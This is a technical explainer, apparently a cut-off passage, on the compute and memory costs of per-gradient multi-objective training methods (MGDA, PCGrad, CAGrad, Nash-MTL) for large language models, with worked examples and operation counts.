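# The cost of per-objective gradients in multi-objective training of large language models

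## What multi-gradient methods compute at each step

Multi-objective training means training one model on several quantities at once. For a large language model, these might be helpfulness and harmlessness, or reasoning and coding. Each objective has its own loss (a number that falls as the model improves) or its own reward. The simplest procedure adds the losses together and trains on the total. Multi-gradient methods instead compute one gradient per objective at every step, compare the gradients, and then merge them into a single change to the model. MGDA, PCGrad, CAGrad and Nash-MTL are well-known examples. Researchers first tried them on networks far smaller than today's language models. In a model with billions of parameters, each gradient is a list of billions of numbers and requires its own backward pass through the network. How much of this computation is unavoidable depends on how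 the methods use the gradients.

### The parts of a training step

A training step begins with the forward pass, which runs a batch of examples through the network layer by layer and computes a loss $L(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the trained parameters. The backward pass applies the chain rule from the last layer to the first to compute the gradient $g = \nabla L(\theta)$, which has one entry per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased. The optimiser then moves the parameters a short way in the direction opposite to the gradient. The simplest update is $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta g$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Adam, the common choice for language models, also averages the gradient over recent steps and rescales every coordinate.

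Most of the extra computation in multi-gradient methods arises because a backward pass starts from a single number. If that number is the sum of $K$ losses $L_i$, the pass returns only the gradient of the sum. Computing each $g_i = \nabla L_i(\theta)$ separately therefore takes $K$ backward passes, one from each loss. One forward pass is enough if all the losses are computed on the same examples.

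Scalarisation avoids the repetition. It picks weights $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_K$ and trains on

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \lambda_i L_i(\theta), \qquad \nabla L(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \lambda_i g_i .$$

The right-hand equation holds because differentiation is linear. The $K$ losses are scalars that are added before the backward pass, so one backward pass is enough for any number of objectives. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *FAMO*, contrast this constant time and memory per step with the time and memory that grow with $K$ for any method that computes and stores all the gradients. Their comparison assumes that a single example can supply every loss. The difference is smaller when each objective has its own data, since those examples need processing in any case.

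The Pareto front is the set of trade-offs where no objective can improve unless another gets worse. In their survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) note that scalarisation with a weighted sum can reach only the convex parts of this front. Where the front is concave, it finds only the endpoints. A more common concern is that weights fixed in advance let some objectives fall behind.

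### Conflict, and the point where no step helps everyone

Let $d$ be the direction given to the optimiser in place of the gradient, so that the parameters move by $-\eta d$. For a small step, loss $L_i$ changes by about $-\eta\, g_i^\top d$. Objective $i$ therefore improves when $g_i^\top d$ is positive and gets worse when it is negative.

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines two gradients as conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative, that is, when $g_i^\top g_j < 0$. Conflict in this sense is often harmless. For example, the gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(-0.5, 1)$ conflict, yet following their average $(0.25, 0.5)$ improves both objectives. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and hypothesize that conflict does damage when it coincides with a large difference in gradient size and with high curvature, because the gain on the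 dominant objective is then overestimated and the loss on the other underestimated. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tests for harm more directly by checking whether any gradient has a negative inner product with the average gradient $g_0 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i g_i$. If one does, following the average makes the corresponding objective worse.

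A point is Pareto stationary if there are weights $w_i \ge 0$, summing to 1, with $\sum_i w_i g_i = 0$. At such a point, no direction improves every objective to first order. If some direction $d$ did, then $g_i^\top d > 0$ for all $i$, so $\sum_i w_i\, g_i^\top d$ would be positive. But this sum equals $(\sum_i w_i g_i)^\top d = 0$. Every Pareto optimal point is Pareto stationary, but a Pareto stationary point need not be Pareto optimal, just as a point where a single loss has zero gradient need not be its minimum.

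When scalarisation converges, it also ends at a Pareto stationary point, because $\sum_i \lambda_i g_i = 0$ with positive $\lambda_i$ meets the definition once the weights are rescaled. A guarantee of reaching such a point therefore doesn't by itself justify computing separate gradients. Multi-gradient methods differ from scalarisation in the path the parameters take during training and in which of the many Pareto stationary points they reach.

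### Four update rules

MGDA, the multiple gradient descent algorithm, goes back to Jean-Antoine Désidéri's work of 2012. Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, brought it to deep networks. It takes as its direction the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the gradients:

$$\min_{w} \Big\| \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i g_i \Big\|^2 \quad \text{with } w_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i w_i = 1 .$$

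This is the min-norm problem. If the answer is zero, the point is Pareto stationary. If it is some nonzero $d$, then $d$ improves every objective. This is because moving a tiny distance from $d$ towards any $g_i$ gives another weighted average of the gradients, which cannot be shorter than $d$, so $g_i^\top d \ge \|d\|^2 > 0$. For two gradients, the weight on $g_1$ has a closed form, $(g_2 - g_1)^\top g_2 / \|g_1 - g_2\|^2$, cut off at 0 and 1. For more than two, Sener and Koltun use the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which starts from equal weights, finds the gradient with the smallest inner product with the current average, shifts weight towards it by the amount that most shortens the average, and repeats until the shift is negligible. MGDA is cautious in that the whole update approaches zero if any one gradient does, as Quinton and Rey (2024) point out in *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective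 Optimization*.

PCGrad, short for projecting conflicting gradients, is the method of Yu and colleagues. It starts a working copy $v_i = g_i$ for each objective and goes through the other objectives in random order. Wherever $v_i^\top g_j < 0$, it removes the offending component:

$$v_i \leftarrow v_i - \frac{v_i^\top g_j}{\|g_j\|^2}\, g_j .$$

The direction is the sum of the $v_i$. Liu and colleagues write it as an average, which differs only by a factor of $K$ and can be offset by adjusting the learning rate. With two objectives, this direction improves both unless their gradients point in exactly opposite directions. With three or more, improvement on every objective isn't guaranteed, because removing a conflict with $g_3$ can bring back a conflict with $g_2$ that an earlier projection removed.

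CAGrad, or conflict-averse gradient descent, stays near the average gradient. Within a ball around $g_0$, it takes the direction whose worst inner product with any gradient is as large as possible:

$$\max_{d}\ \min_{i}\ g_i^\top d \quad \text{with } \|d - g_0\| \le c\,\|g_0\| .$$

The constant $c$ sets how far the update may stray. At $c = 0$ the rule is plain averaging, and as $c$ grows without limit its direction approaches that of MGDA. For $c < 1$, Liu and colleagues prove convergence to a stationary point of the average loss, which MGDA and PCGrad do not offer. Searching over $d$ directly would mean an optimisation problem with as many unknowns as the network has parameters. They solve an equivalent problem in $K$ unknowns instead. With $g_w = \sum_i w_i g_i$ and $w$ restricted as in MGDA,

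$$\min_{w}\ g_w^\top g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\|g_w\| , \qquad d = g_0 + \frac{c\,\|g_0\|}{\|g_w\|}\, g_w .$$

Nash-MTL treats the step as a negotiation. Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game*, model each objective as a player whose payoff from a direction $d$ is $g_i^\top d$. The possible agreements are the directions in a small ball, and failure to agree means staying put. John Nash's bargaining axioms then single out one solution, the $d$ that maximises $\sum_i \log(g_i^\top d)$. At that maximum the derivative $\sum_i g_i / (g_i^\top d)$ must point along $d$ itself. Fixing the scale gives $d = \sum_i \alpha_i g_i$ with $\alpha_i = 1/(g_i^\top d)$, or, with the gradients as columns of a matrix $G$,

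$$G^\top G\,\alpha = 1/\alpha ,$$

where the division on the right is entry by entry. The derivation assumes that the gradients are linearly independent away from Pareto stationary points. Multiplying one loss by 100 divides its $\alpha_i$ by 100 and leaves $d$ unchanged, so an objective cannot dominate merely because its loss has larger units.

### Why the inner products are enough

The matrix $M = G^\top G$ in the last equation is the Gram matrix, the $K$ by $K$ table with entries $M_{ij} = g_i^\top g_j$. These entries determine the length of every gradient and the angle between every pair. All four rules return a weighted sum of the gradients, with weights that can be computed from $M$ alone.

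- For MGDA, the quantity to minimise is $\|\sum_i w_i g_i\|^2 = w^\top M w$. The gradients appear nowhere else, and Sener and Koltun's solver in fact computes $M$ once and then works only with it.
- For PCGrad, write the working copy as $v_i = \sum_k a_k g_k$, starting with $a_i = 1$ and the rest zero. The conflict test is the sign of $\sum_k a_k M_{kj}$, and the projection subtracts that number divided by $M_{jj}$ from $a_j$. So every working copy remains a weighted sum, with coefficients that depend on $M$ and on the random order of the objectives.
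- For CAGrad, $\|g_w\|^2 = w^\top M w$. The terms $g_w^\top g_0$ and $\|g_0\|^2$ are averages of entries of $M$, weighted by $w$ in the case of $g_w^\top g_0$. The final weight on $g_i$ is $\frac{1}{K} + c\,\|g_0\|\,w_i / \|g_w\|$.
- For Nash-MTL, the equation for $\alpha$ contains nothing but $M$.

One reason to make the update a weighted sum of the gradients is that, as Quinton and Rey observe, any part of an update perpendicular to all the gradients lengthens the step without changing any objective to first order.

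A model with seven billion parameters and four objectives has four gradients of seven billion numbers each, but their Gram matrix $M$ has only ten distinct entries. A weighted sum of gradients is the gradient of a weighted loss, with the weights held constant, so each of these methods is scalarisation with weights that change at every step. Given $M$, one could compute the weights, scale the losses and run one ordinary backward pass. The separate gradients are needed only to find $M$, and Quinton and Rey use this fact to avoid storing them all.

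### Two gradients worked through

For example, the gradients $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-3, 1)$ have a Gram matrix with diagonal entries 1 and 10 and off-diagonal entries $-3$. The gradients therefore conflict, at an angle of about 162 degrees, and $g_2$ is about three times as long as $g_1$. Their average is $(-1, 0.5)$. Its inner product with $g_1$ is $-1$, so a step along the average makes objective 1 worse.

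MGDA's closed form puts the weight $(10 + 3)/17 = 13/17$ on $g_1$ and $4/17$ on $g_2$. The direction is $(1/17, 4/17)$, and its inner product with each gradient is $1/17$, so both objectives improve at the same slow rate. PCGrad turns $g_1$ into $(1, 0) + 0.3 \cdot (-3, 1) = (0.1, 0.3)$ and $g_2$ into $(-3, 1) + 3 \cdot (1, 0) = (0, 1)$. The sum is $(0.1, 1.3)$, which also improves both objectives, but objective 2 gains ten times as much as objective 1. The table adds the other two rules. A positive number in the last two columns means the objective improves.

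| Rule | Weight on $g_1$ | Weight on $g_2$ | Direction $d$ | $g_1^\top d$ | $g_2^\top d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | (−1, 0.5) | −1 | 3.5 |
| MGDA | 13/17 | 4/17 | (1/17, 4/17) | 1/17 | 1/17 |
| PCGrad | 4 | 1.3 | (0.1, 1.3) | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| CAGrad, $c = 0.5$ | 1.059 | 0.5 | (−0.441, 0.5) | −0.441 | 1.823 |
| CAGrad, $c = 0.9$ | 1.506 | 0.5 | (0.006, 0.5) | 0.006 | 0.481 |
| Nash-MTL | 4.414 | 1.396 | (0.227, 1.396) | 0.227 | 0.716 |

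CAGrad is the exception. At $c = 0.5$ it reduces the harm to objective 1 but does not eliminate it, and in this example both objectives improve only when $c$ is above about 0.894. This is consistent with its design, which guarantees progress on the average loss rather than on every loss. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues chose $c = 0.4$ for a three-objective vision benchmark and $c = 0.9$ for a set of ten robot tasks.

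The signs in the table hold for plain gradient descent, but language models mostly train with Adam. Adam's first step moves each coordinate by about the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient entry, so MGDA's $(1/17, 4/17)$ becomes a step along $(1, 1)$. That step's inner product with $g_2$ is $-2$, so objective 2 gets worse. This is an extreme case, since later steps mix in past gradients, but it shows that a direction that improves every objective under plain gradient descent may not do so under Adam.

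### A rule that needs the coordinates

GradDrop (gradient sign dropout), from *Just Pick a Sign* (Chen, Luong and colleagues, 2020), differs from this pattern because it treats each coordinate separately. It computes a purity score for each coordinate, $P = \frac{1}{2}\big(1 + \sum_i g_i / \sum_i |g_i|\big)$, where $g_i$ is now the single entry at that coordinate. With probability $P$ it keeps the positive entries and discards the negative ones, and otherwise it does the reverse. In the example, the first coordinate holds 1 and $-3$, so $P = 0.25$, and the second holds 0 and 1, so $P = 1$. The result is $(1, 1)$ with probability 0.25 and $(-3, 1)$ with probability 0.75.

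Rotating both gradients by 45 degrees leaves the Gram matrix unchanged, so the four rules above would return the same weights (PCGrad's random order makes no difference with two objectives). But the gradients now have opposite signs in both coordinates, with purity scores of 0.2 and one third, so GradDrop gives a different set of outcomes. GradDrop therefore can't be computed from inner products alone. Chen and colleagues limit the overhead in another way, by applying the rule at a layer of activations, usually the last one before the prediction heads, instead of to the parameters.

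### Four separate costs

A multi-gradient step requires $K$ backward passes, one per objective, whereas scalarisation requires one. Sener and Koltun count a single forward pass in addition to these backward passes. Since a backward pass usually takes more computation than a forward pass, they expect training time to grow roughly in proportion to $K$.

Scalarisation stores one gradient, while the standard form of multi-gradient methods stores all of $G$, which has a row for every trained parameter and a column for every objective. Computing the gradients one after another does not shrink $G$ if the rule uses them all at the end.

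Training a large model also requires communication, because each batch is split across many devices that must sum their contributions to the gradient at every step. With $K$ gradients, they must compute $K$ such sums. Exchanging only inner products does not straightforwardly avoid this, because the inner product of two sums includes inner products of gradients held on different devices.

Finally, the method solves for the weights. Liu and colleagues say this usually takes far less time than one backward pass when there are fewer than ten objectives. It can still take most of the time when the network is tiny. In the FAMO experiments, on a toy problem with two parameters, Nash-MTL was about 25 times slower than a method that runs at Adam's speed, because Nash-MTL solves a series of convex problems at each step. The time also depends on the implementation. On fifty robot tasks, an update took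 59.8 seconds with PCGrad and 27.8 seconds with CAGrad, although both need the same fifty gradients. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to PCGrad's loop, which projects gradients against one another in sequence. The same loop would only have to process a 50 by 50 table if it ran on the coefficients instead.

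## How much computation the extra backward passes add

A multi-gradient method with four objectives runs four backward passes where scalarisation runs one. A training step can take less than four times as long, because the forward pass may not need repeating, and each backward pass covers fewer examples when each objective has its own data. Counting the arithmetic operations gives the size of both effects.

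### Six operations per parameter and token

Nearly all the arithmetic in a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, is matrix multiplication. Take one layer, which multiplies the vector $x$ for a single token (a word or part of a word) by a weight matrix $W$ with $p$ entries to produce an output $y$. Each entry takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass costs $2p$ operations. For the backward pass, *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on Earth-observation models, counts two further products of the same size:

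$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\, W, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \Big(\frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\Big)^{\top} x .$$

The left-hand product passes the gradient to the layer below, and the right-hand product gives the entries of the gradient $g$ that belong to $W$. Each takes $2p$ operations.

A dense transformer uses every parameter for every token. With $P$ parameters and $n$ tokens, it needs about $2Pn$ operations for the forward pass and $4Pn$ for the backward pass, so about $6Pn$ in total. Half of the backward operations compute gradients for the activations (the intermediate values that pass between layers), and half compute gradients for the weights. For a model with seven billion parameters and a batch of 100,000 tokens, the total is about $4.2 \times 10^{15}$ operations, two thirds of them in the backward pass.

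This count leaves out attention, the part of the network where tokens exchange information. Attention compares tokens with one another, and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts these comparisons separately because they involve no parameters. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) gives the forward cost of one layer, for $B$ sequences of $s$ tokens and vectors of length $h$, as

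$$24Bsh^2 + 4Bs^2h .$$

The left-hand term is two operations per weight per token, for the layer's $12h^2$ weights and $Bs$ tokens. The right-hand term is attention, which equals $s/(6h)$ times the left-hand term. With $h = 4{,}096$, attention adds a sixth to the weights' computation at a sequence length of 4,096 tokens. At 32,768 tokens, it takes a third more computation than the weights, so $6Pn$ is a poor estimate of the total for long sequences. But both terms double in the backward pass, so it still takes twice as much computation as the forward pass, and the comparison with scalarisation depends only on this ratio. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) assumes the same ratio in a count that includes attention.

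### Separate data: the same total

Suppose each objective has its own examples and the batch of $n$ tokens divides equally among them. A multi-gradient method runs a forward and a backward pass on $n/K$ tokens for each objective, at a cost of

$$K \cdot 6P \cdot \frac{n}{K} = 6Pn .$$

Scalarisation on the same batch also takes $6Pn$ floating-point operations. Computing per-objective gradients requires more passes, but each is shorter, and large training runs already split a batch into smaller pieces and process them one after another or on different devices.

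In much of supervised fine-tuning, each objective has its own data, because an example usually has one target text and therefore one loss. Hoang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution*, treat each language as an objective and train models of four to eight billion parameters on up to eight languages at once. Each GPU processes examples from one language, so the gradient it computes is already a per-objective gradient. This takes one forward and one backward pass, as in ordinary training. Hoang and colleagues say the standard form of MGDA, PCGrad or CAGrad is hard to use at this scale because of the memory for complete gradients and the delay in combining them across devices, and they don't list extra arithmetic as a problem.

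A gradient computed from $n/K$ tokens is a noisier estimate than one computed from $n$ tokens. In the Gram matrix, this noise adds the variance of the estimate to each squared length $g_i^\top g_i$, but the products between different objectives stay correct on average if their examples are independent. The gradients therefore look longer and closer to perpendicular than they are. Using more tokens per objective would reduce the error but require more computation.

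The equality also assumes that the examples differ between objectives. In *MGDA-Decoupled*, Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026) use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. Their data come from UltraFeedback, which has four responses to each prompt, each rated for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. They form all six pairs of responses, build one dataset per objective, and drop a pair from a dataset when its two responses have the same score on that objective. The same pair can therefore appear in all four datasets, in which case the model has to process it four times.

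MGDA adds no passes over the data compared with equal weighting on those four datasets. However, Vári-Kakas and colleagues process up to about four times as many pairs per epoch as their simpler baseline, which adds the four ratings together before forming the pairs and needs each pair only once. The extra computation comes from splitting the data, so equal weighting on the split data would require it too.

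### Shared data: the backward passes repeat

With shared data, every objective has a loss on the same $n$ tokens. This is common in RLHF, where several reward models score the same response. One forward pass serves all the losses, provided that its activations stay in memory until the last backward pass has finished. The backward passes have no such shortcut. Each loss starts with its own gradient at the output, so both products in every layer have to run again for each objective. The cost relative to an ordinary step is

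$$\frac{2 + 4K}{6} ,$$

or 2.33 for three objectives and 5.67 for eight.

Many large runs cannot keep all the activations, however. They use activation recomputation, also known as checkpointing, which discards most activations during the forward pass and recomputes them when the backward pass needs them. This adds another $2Pn$ operations. *Layered gradient accumulation and modular pipeline parallelism* (2021) accordingly puts an ordinary step with recomputation at eight operations per parameter and token instead of six. If each of the $K$ backward passes recomputes the activations for itself, the ratio becomes

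$$\frac{2 + 6K}{8} .$$

The simplest implementations rerun the forward pass as well as the backward pass for each of the $K$ objectives, so a training step takes exactly $K$ times as much computation as a step with a single objective.

All these ratios have the same form. If $\beta$ is the share of an ordinary step that each further objective repeats, the step grows by the factor

$$1 + (K - 1)\,\beta .$$

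$\beta$ is two thirds with retained activations, three quarters with recomputation, and 1 with a rerun of the forward pass. The table gives the resulting factors, each relative to scalarisation on the same $n$ tokens with the same treatment of activations.

| Objectives $K$ | Separate data | Shared data, activations kept | Shared data, full recomputation | Shared data, forward pass rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
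| 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.33 | 2.50 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3.00 | 3.25 | 4 |
| 8 | 1 | 5.67 | 6.25 | 8 |
| 10 | 1 | 7.00 | 7.75 | 10 |

A program could lower the factors for recomputation by recomputing each block of layers once and carrying all $K$ gradients through it before moving to the block below. The ratio would then be $(4 + 4K)/8$, or 4.5 for eight objectives instead of 6.25. However, the gradients of all $K$ losses with respect to the activations would have to be in memory at the same time.

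Any computation that a step does only once lowers $\beta$. DPO, for example, runs a frozen copy of the original model forward on every pair, which takes another $2Pn$ operations unless the results are already stored. An ordinary DPO step then takes $8Pn$ operations, half of them in the backward pass that is repeated for each objective. Four objectives on shared pairs would multiply the step's computation by 2.5 instead of 3. Generating rollouts in reinforcement learning also lowers $\beta$, and can lower it much more. Low-rank adapters change the count differently, because the frozen matrices need no weight gradients.

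### Does the weight calculation make these methods infeasible?

*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) argues that MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad become "computationally infeasible" at the scale of large language models because, after the backward passes, the min-norm problem takes on the order of $K^2P$ operations for $K$ objectives and $P$ parameters. The paper's method, PAMA, computes its weights from advantages instead of gradients, which takes on the order of $K$ operations. In the paper's example, with ten objectives and $10^{10}$ parameters, the older methods need roughly $10^{12}$ operations and PAMA needs ten.

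For ten objectives, the Gram matrix of the gradients has 55 distinct entries. Each is an inner product that takes $2P$ operations, where $P$ is the number of parameters, so a model with $P = 10^{10}$ needs about $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ operations. The remaining problem has only ten unknowns. Solving it for $K$ objectives takes a number of operations that He and Maghsudi put at about $K^{7/2}$ times a factor for the required accuracy. For $K = 10$, $K^{7/2}$ is about 3,000, which is negligible compared with computing the matrix.

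But $10^{12}$ operations are few beside the training itself. One backward pass through the same model over 100,000 tokens takes

$$4 \times 10^{10} \times 10^{5} = 4 \times 10^{15}$$

operations, about 4,000 times as many. Ten such passes take $4 \times 10^{16}$, so the weight calculation adds about 0.0025% to them. For shared data in general, the ratio of the two costs is

$$\frac{K^2 P}{4KPn} = \frac{K}{4n} .$$

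A larger model increases the computation for the Gram matrix and for the backward passes in the same proportion, so their ratio doesn't depend on the number of parameters. With ten objectives, the two would take equal computation only if the batch held two or three tokens. With separate data for each objective, the passes are shorter, and the two would be equal at 25 tokens.

The cancellation is less exact for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Computing the Gram matrix involves every trained parameter, while the computation in the backward pass depends only on the active ones. For a model with twenty times as many total parameters as active ones, the ratio would be twenty times higher, or 0.05% in the example.

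Operation counts somewhat understate the time needed to compute the Gram matrix, because an inner product does little arithmetic for each number it reads and is therefore limited by memory speed. Suppose a device has room for all ten gradients at two bytes per number, reads 2 terabytes per second and sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second. The ten backward passes take about 100 seconds. Reading the gradients afresh for every pair takes about one second, so the weight calculation adds about 1% to the time of the passes. A program that reads each gradient once and computes all the products together would need about a tenth of a second. Even if PCGrad projects full gradients against one another instead of working with coefficients, its 90 projections take at most $3.6 \times 10^{12}$ operations, less than a thousandth of the operations in one backward pass.

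The comparison with PAMA's ten operations leaves out the rest of the training step. After choosing its weights, PAMA still has to run a forward and a backward pass to update the model, which takes $6Pn$ operations. A multi-gradient method with ten objectives and shared data takes $42Pn$. For this part of the step, that is seven times as many, not the $10^{11}$ times that the example suggests. A factor of seven is still large, and He and Maghsudi have a stronger case when they object to computing a full gradient for every objective. Their storage argument is also stronger than the one based on $K^2P$, since ten gradients of $10^{10}$ numbers fill 200 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

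Their experiments don't test the claim of infeasibility. The only multi-gradient baseline is MGDA-UB, which gets its weights from a bound that takes less computation, and they compare rewards, not step times. They train their seven-billion-parameter model with LoRA, so the vectors in an exact min-norm problem would have covered only the small added matrices, not all seven billion parameters. More recent work has used per-objective gradients on models large enough that the argument should already apply. Vári-Kakas and colleagues combine four per-objective gradients while training all the parameters of a 2.6-billion-parameter model, and Hoang and colleagues apply MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad to eight-billion-parameter models, one block of parameters at a time.

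*Feed m Birds with One Scone* (2026) gives the computation per iteration of MGDA and its relatives as proportional to $KP$, not $K^2P$, because it counts the gradients but not the products between them. Neither expression includes the number of tokens, although the computation in every backward pass scales with it. Both expressions are useful for comparing methods on a fixed batch, but they don't measure how much computation the calculation takes relative to a training step.

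### Measured times

*FAMO* (Liu et al., 2023) contains the best-known timing comparison, which used networks for images and molecules. The paper reports the average training time per epoch relative to scalarisation on four benchmarks with 2, 3, 11 and 40 tasks, but gives no parameter counts. Within each benchmark, the tasks share the same data. For example, one photograph of a face has 40 labels, and one molecule has 11 properties to predict. The FAMO method, which adjusts its weights from the losses and runs one backward pass, took barely longer than scalarisation on every benchmark. Nash-MTL and other methods that compute every task's gradient took much longer, and their times rose with the number of tasks.

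This agrees in direction with the operation count. If the tasks share all the parameters and the activations stay in memory, the formula gives factors of 1.67, 2.33, 7.67 and 27 for the four benchmarks. Real networks have some layers that serve only one task, which lowers the factor slightly because the other tasks' gradients never pass through those layers.

Times on small networks also include overhead that matters less in a language model, such as solving for the weights, which takes no longer for a larger model once the Gram matrix exists. A reinforcement-learning result in *FAMO* suggests that this overhead can be large. On ten robot tasks, Liu and colleagues report that FAMO was significantly faster than Nash-MTL even when Nash-MTL updated its weights only once every 100 steps. By the operation count, computing ten gradients once in 100 steps should lengthen training by less than a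 tenth, even if the forward pass reruns for each gradient. Any larger gap would have to come from something other than the backward passes, such as the solver or the code around it. These older results are therefore good evidence that the time grows with $K$, but the exact slowdown factors don't apply to models with billions of parameters.

Measurements from 2026 on language models cover only single-objective training, but they can still test the operation counts. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) breaks down the step time of three models on one A40 GPU. Its method picks out the most useful examples in a batch and computes weight gradients only for those. When it kept four examples, the time for the weight gradients fell from 27.5 to 21.6 milliseconds (1.3-fold) on a model with 360 million parameters, and from 338 to 126 milliseconds (2.7-fold) on one with three billion. The method skipped the same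 kind of work in both, but fixed overheads take up much of the time on a small model, so operation counts are a weak guide to it.

*Gradient Under Microscope* (2026) reports a similar mismatch between operation count and running time for the language model in its benchmark. Full recomputation should lengthen a step by a third, from six operations to eight, but checkpointing lengthened an epoch by 45% with plain stochastic gradient descent, from 22.51 to 32.64 seconds, and by 58% with the Adadelta optimiser. The GPU was busy only 8 to 15% of the time, so the recomputation added sequential work that the hardware couldn't overlap with anything else.

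These figures also give a rough estimate of $\beta$. If recomputing the activations takes as long as the original forward pass, the forward pass takes 45 to 58% of an ordinary step, which leaves at most 42 to 55% for the backward pass instead of two thirds. Eight objectives on shared data would then multiply the step time by at most 3.9 to 4.9, compared with 5.67 from the operation count. The estimate is uncertain because checkpointing has other overheads, which would make the forward pass look longer than it is. Timing the backward pass in a few ordinary steps gives $\beta$ directly for a particular model, before anyone implements a multi-gradient method.

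## Where the gradients are stored, on one device and across many

When each objective has its own data, the extra backward passes add no arithmetic, but the standard implementation must still hold all $K$ gradients in memory until it merges them.

### Bytes per parameter

Large models usually train in mixed precision. The forward and backward passes use 16-bit numbers, while the optimiser keeps 32-bit copies so that rounding doesn't swallow small updates. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, count the memory that this takes with Adam, per parameter:

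- 2 bytes for the 16-bit parameter
- 2 bytes for its 16-bit gradient
- 4 bytes for the 32-bit copy of the parameter
- 4 bytes for Adam's running average of the gradient
- 4 bytes for Adam's running average of the squared gradient

The total is 16 bytes, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the same convention. The gradient accounts for only an eighth of it. A multi-gradient method hands Adam one merged direction, so the optimiser's 12 bytes don't multiply with the number of objectives. The merged direction can overwrite one of the gradients. With $P$ parameters, the total is therefore

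$$(14 + 2K)\,P \text{ bytes.}$$

| Model | One 16-bit gradient | Total, one gradient | Total, $K = 4$ | Total, $K = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 14 GB | 112 GB | 154 GB | 210 GB |
| 70 billion parameters | 140 GB | 1,120 GB | 1,540 GB | 2,100 GB |

Four objectives raise this total by 38%, although on shared data they triple the arithmetic of a step. The memory increase is larger for programs that keep gradients in 32 bits, as some do to limit rounding error when summing many small contributions. Each further objective then takes 4 bytes per parameter, or 28 GB for the smaller model and 280 GB for the larger one. With LoRA, only the small added matrices have gradients, so the extra buffers are far smaller.

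Training needs more memory than these totals. Programs often copy all the gradients into one flat buffer before summing them across devices. Rajbhandari and colleagues calculate that a 32-bit buffer takes 12 GB for a model with three billion parameters. They also saw very large models run out of memory with over 30% still free, because the free memory was split into pieces too small to use.

Gradients can also go to the computer's main memory. *Systems for Parallel and Distributed Large-Model Deep Learning Training* (2023) describes a version of ZeRO that moves the gradients and the optimiser state there and runs Adam on the CPU. A multi-gradient method could send all its gradients the same way, and the CPU could compute the inner products. With seven billion parameters and four objectives, it would transfer 56 GB per step, instead of 14 GB for a single gradient. Over a link that carries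 25 GB per second, this takes 2.2 seconds instead of 0.6. Rajbhandari and colleagues cite earlier work on offloading in which transfers took up to half the training time, even with one gradient.

### Activations during repeated backward passes

In ordinary training, the program frees a layer's activations once the backward pass has gone through that layer, and new weight gradients can use that memory. With several losses on shared data, every backward pass uses the same activations, so the program has to keep them until the last pass or recompute them.

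Suppose the activations take $A$ bytes and one gradient takes $G$, and that during a backward pass the activations shrink at the same relative rate as the gradient grows. Beyond the parameters and the optimiser state, an ordinary step needs at most $\max(A, G)$ bytes. A step with $K$ objectives needs

$$(K - 1)\,G + \max(A, G) ,$$

because $K - 1$ finished gradients and all the activations are in memory when the last backward pass begins. Rerunning the forward pass for each objective on the same examples gives the same peak. Keeping the activations between passes therefore saves arithmetic without requiring more memory at the worst moment.

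Rajbhandari and colleagues report that GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, needs about 60 GB for activations when it trains on 32 sequences of about a thousand tokens, and 3 GB for one 16-bit gradient. The peak memory for activations and gradients is then 60 GB for one objective and 69 GB for four. Checkpointing reduces the activations to about 8 GB and the two peaks to 8 and 17 GB. The extra gradients for four objectives therefore raise the peak by 15% without checkpointing, but more than double it with checkpointing.

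### Gradient accumulation

A large batch often doesn't fit in memory even with checkpointing. With gradient accumulation, the program splits the batch into micro-batches, processes them one after another, and adds their gradients into a single buffer. It can free each micro-batch's activations before processing the next, so it needs activation memory for only one micro-batch at a time.

A multi-gradient method needs $K$ such buffers, and each has to last until the final micro-batch. Adding up the Gram matrices of the micro-batches instead doesn't work. If $g_i^{(a)}$ is the gradient of objective $i$ on micro-batch $a$, and the accumulated gradient $g_i$ is the average over $m$ micro-batches, then

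$$g_i^\top g_j = \frac{1}{m^2} \sum_{a=1}^{m} \sum_{b=1}^{m} \big(g_i^{(a)}\big)^\top g_j^{(b)} ,$$

and most of these terms pair gradients from different micro-batches. For example, take a model with one parameter and two micro-batches. Objective 1 has gradients 3 and $-1$, and objective 2 has gradients $-1$ and 3. The objectives conflict on both micro-batches, with an inner product of $-3$ each time. But both accumulated gradients equal 1, so over the whole batch the objectives agree completely.

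Merging the gradients after every micro-batch and accumulating only the merged direction saves no memory, because the program still holds $K$ gradients during each merge, plus the running sum. It also changes the update.

### ZeRO and FSDP

In data-parallel training, $N$ GPUs split the batch, sum their gradients and all make the same update, so every GPU stores the same parameters and optimiser state. ZeRO, the zero redundancy optimizer of Rajbhandari and colleagues, removes the duplicates in three stages:

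- Stage 1 splits the optimiser state. Each GPU updates its own $1/N$ of the parameters and sends the new values to the others.
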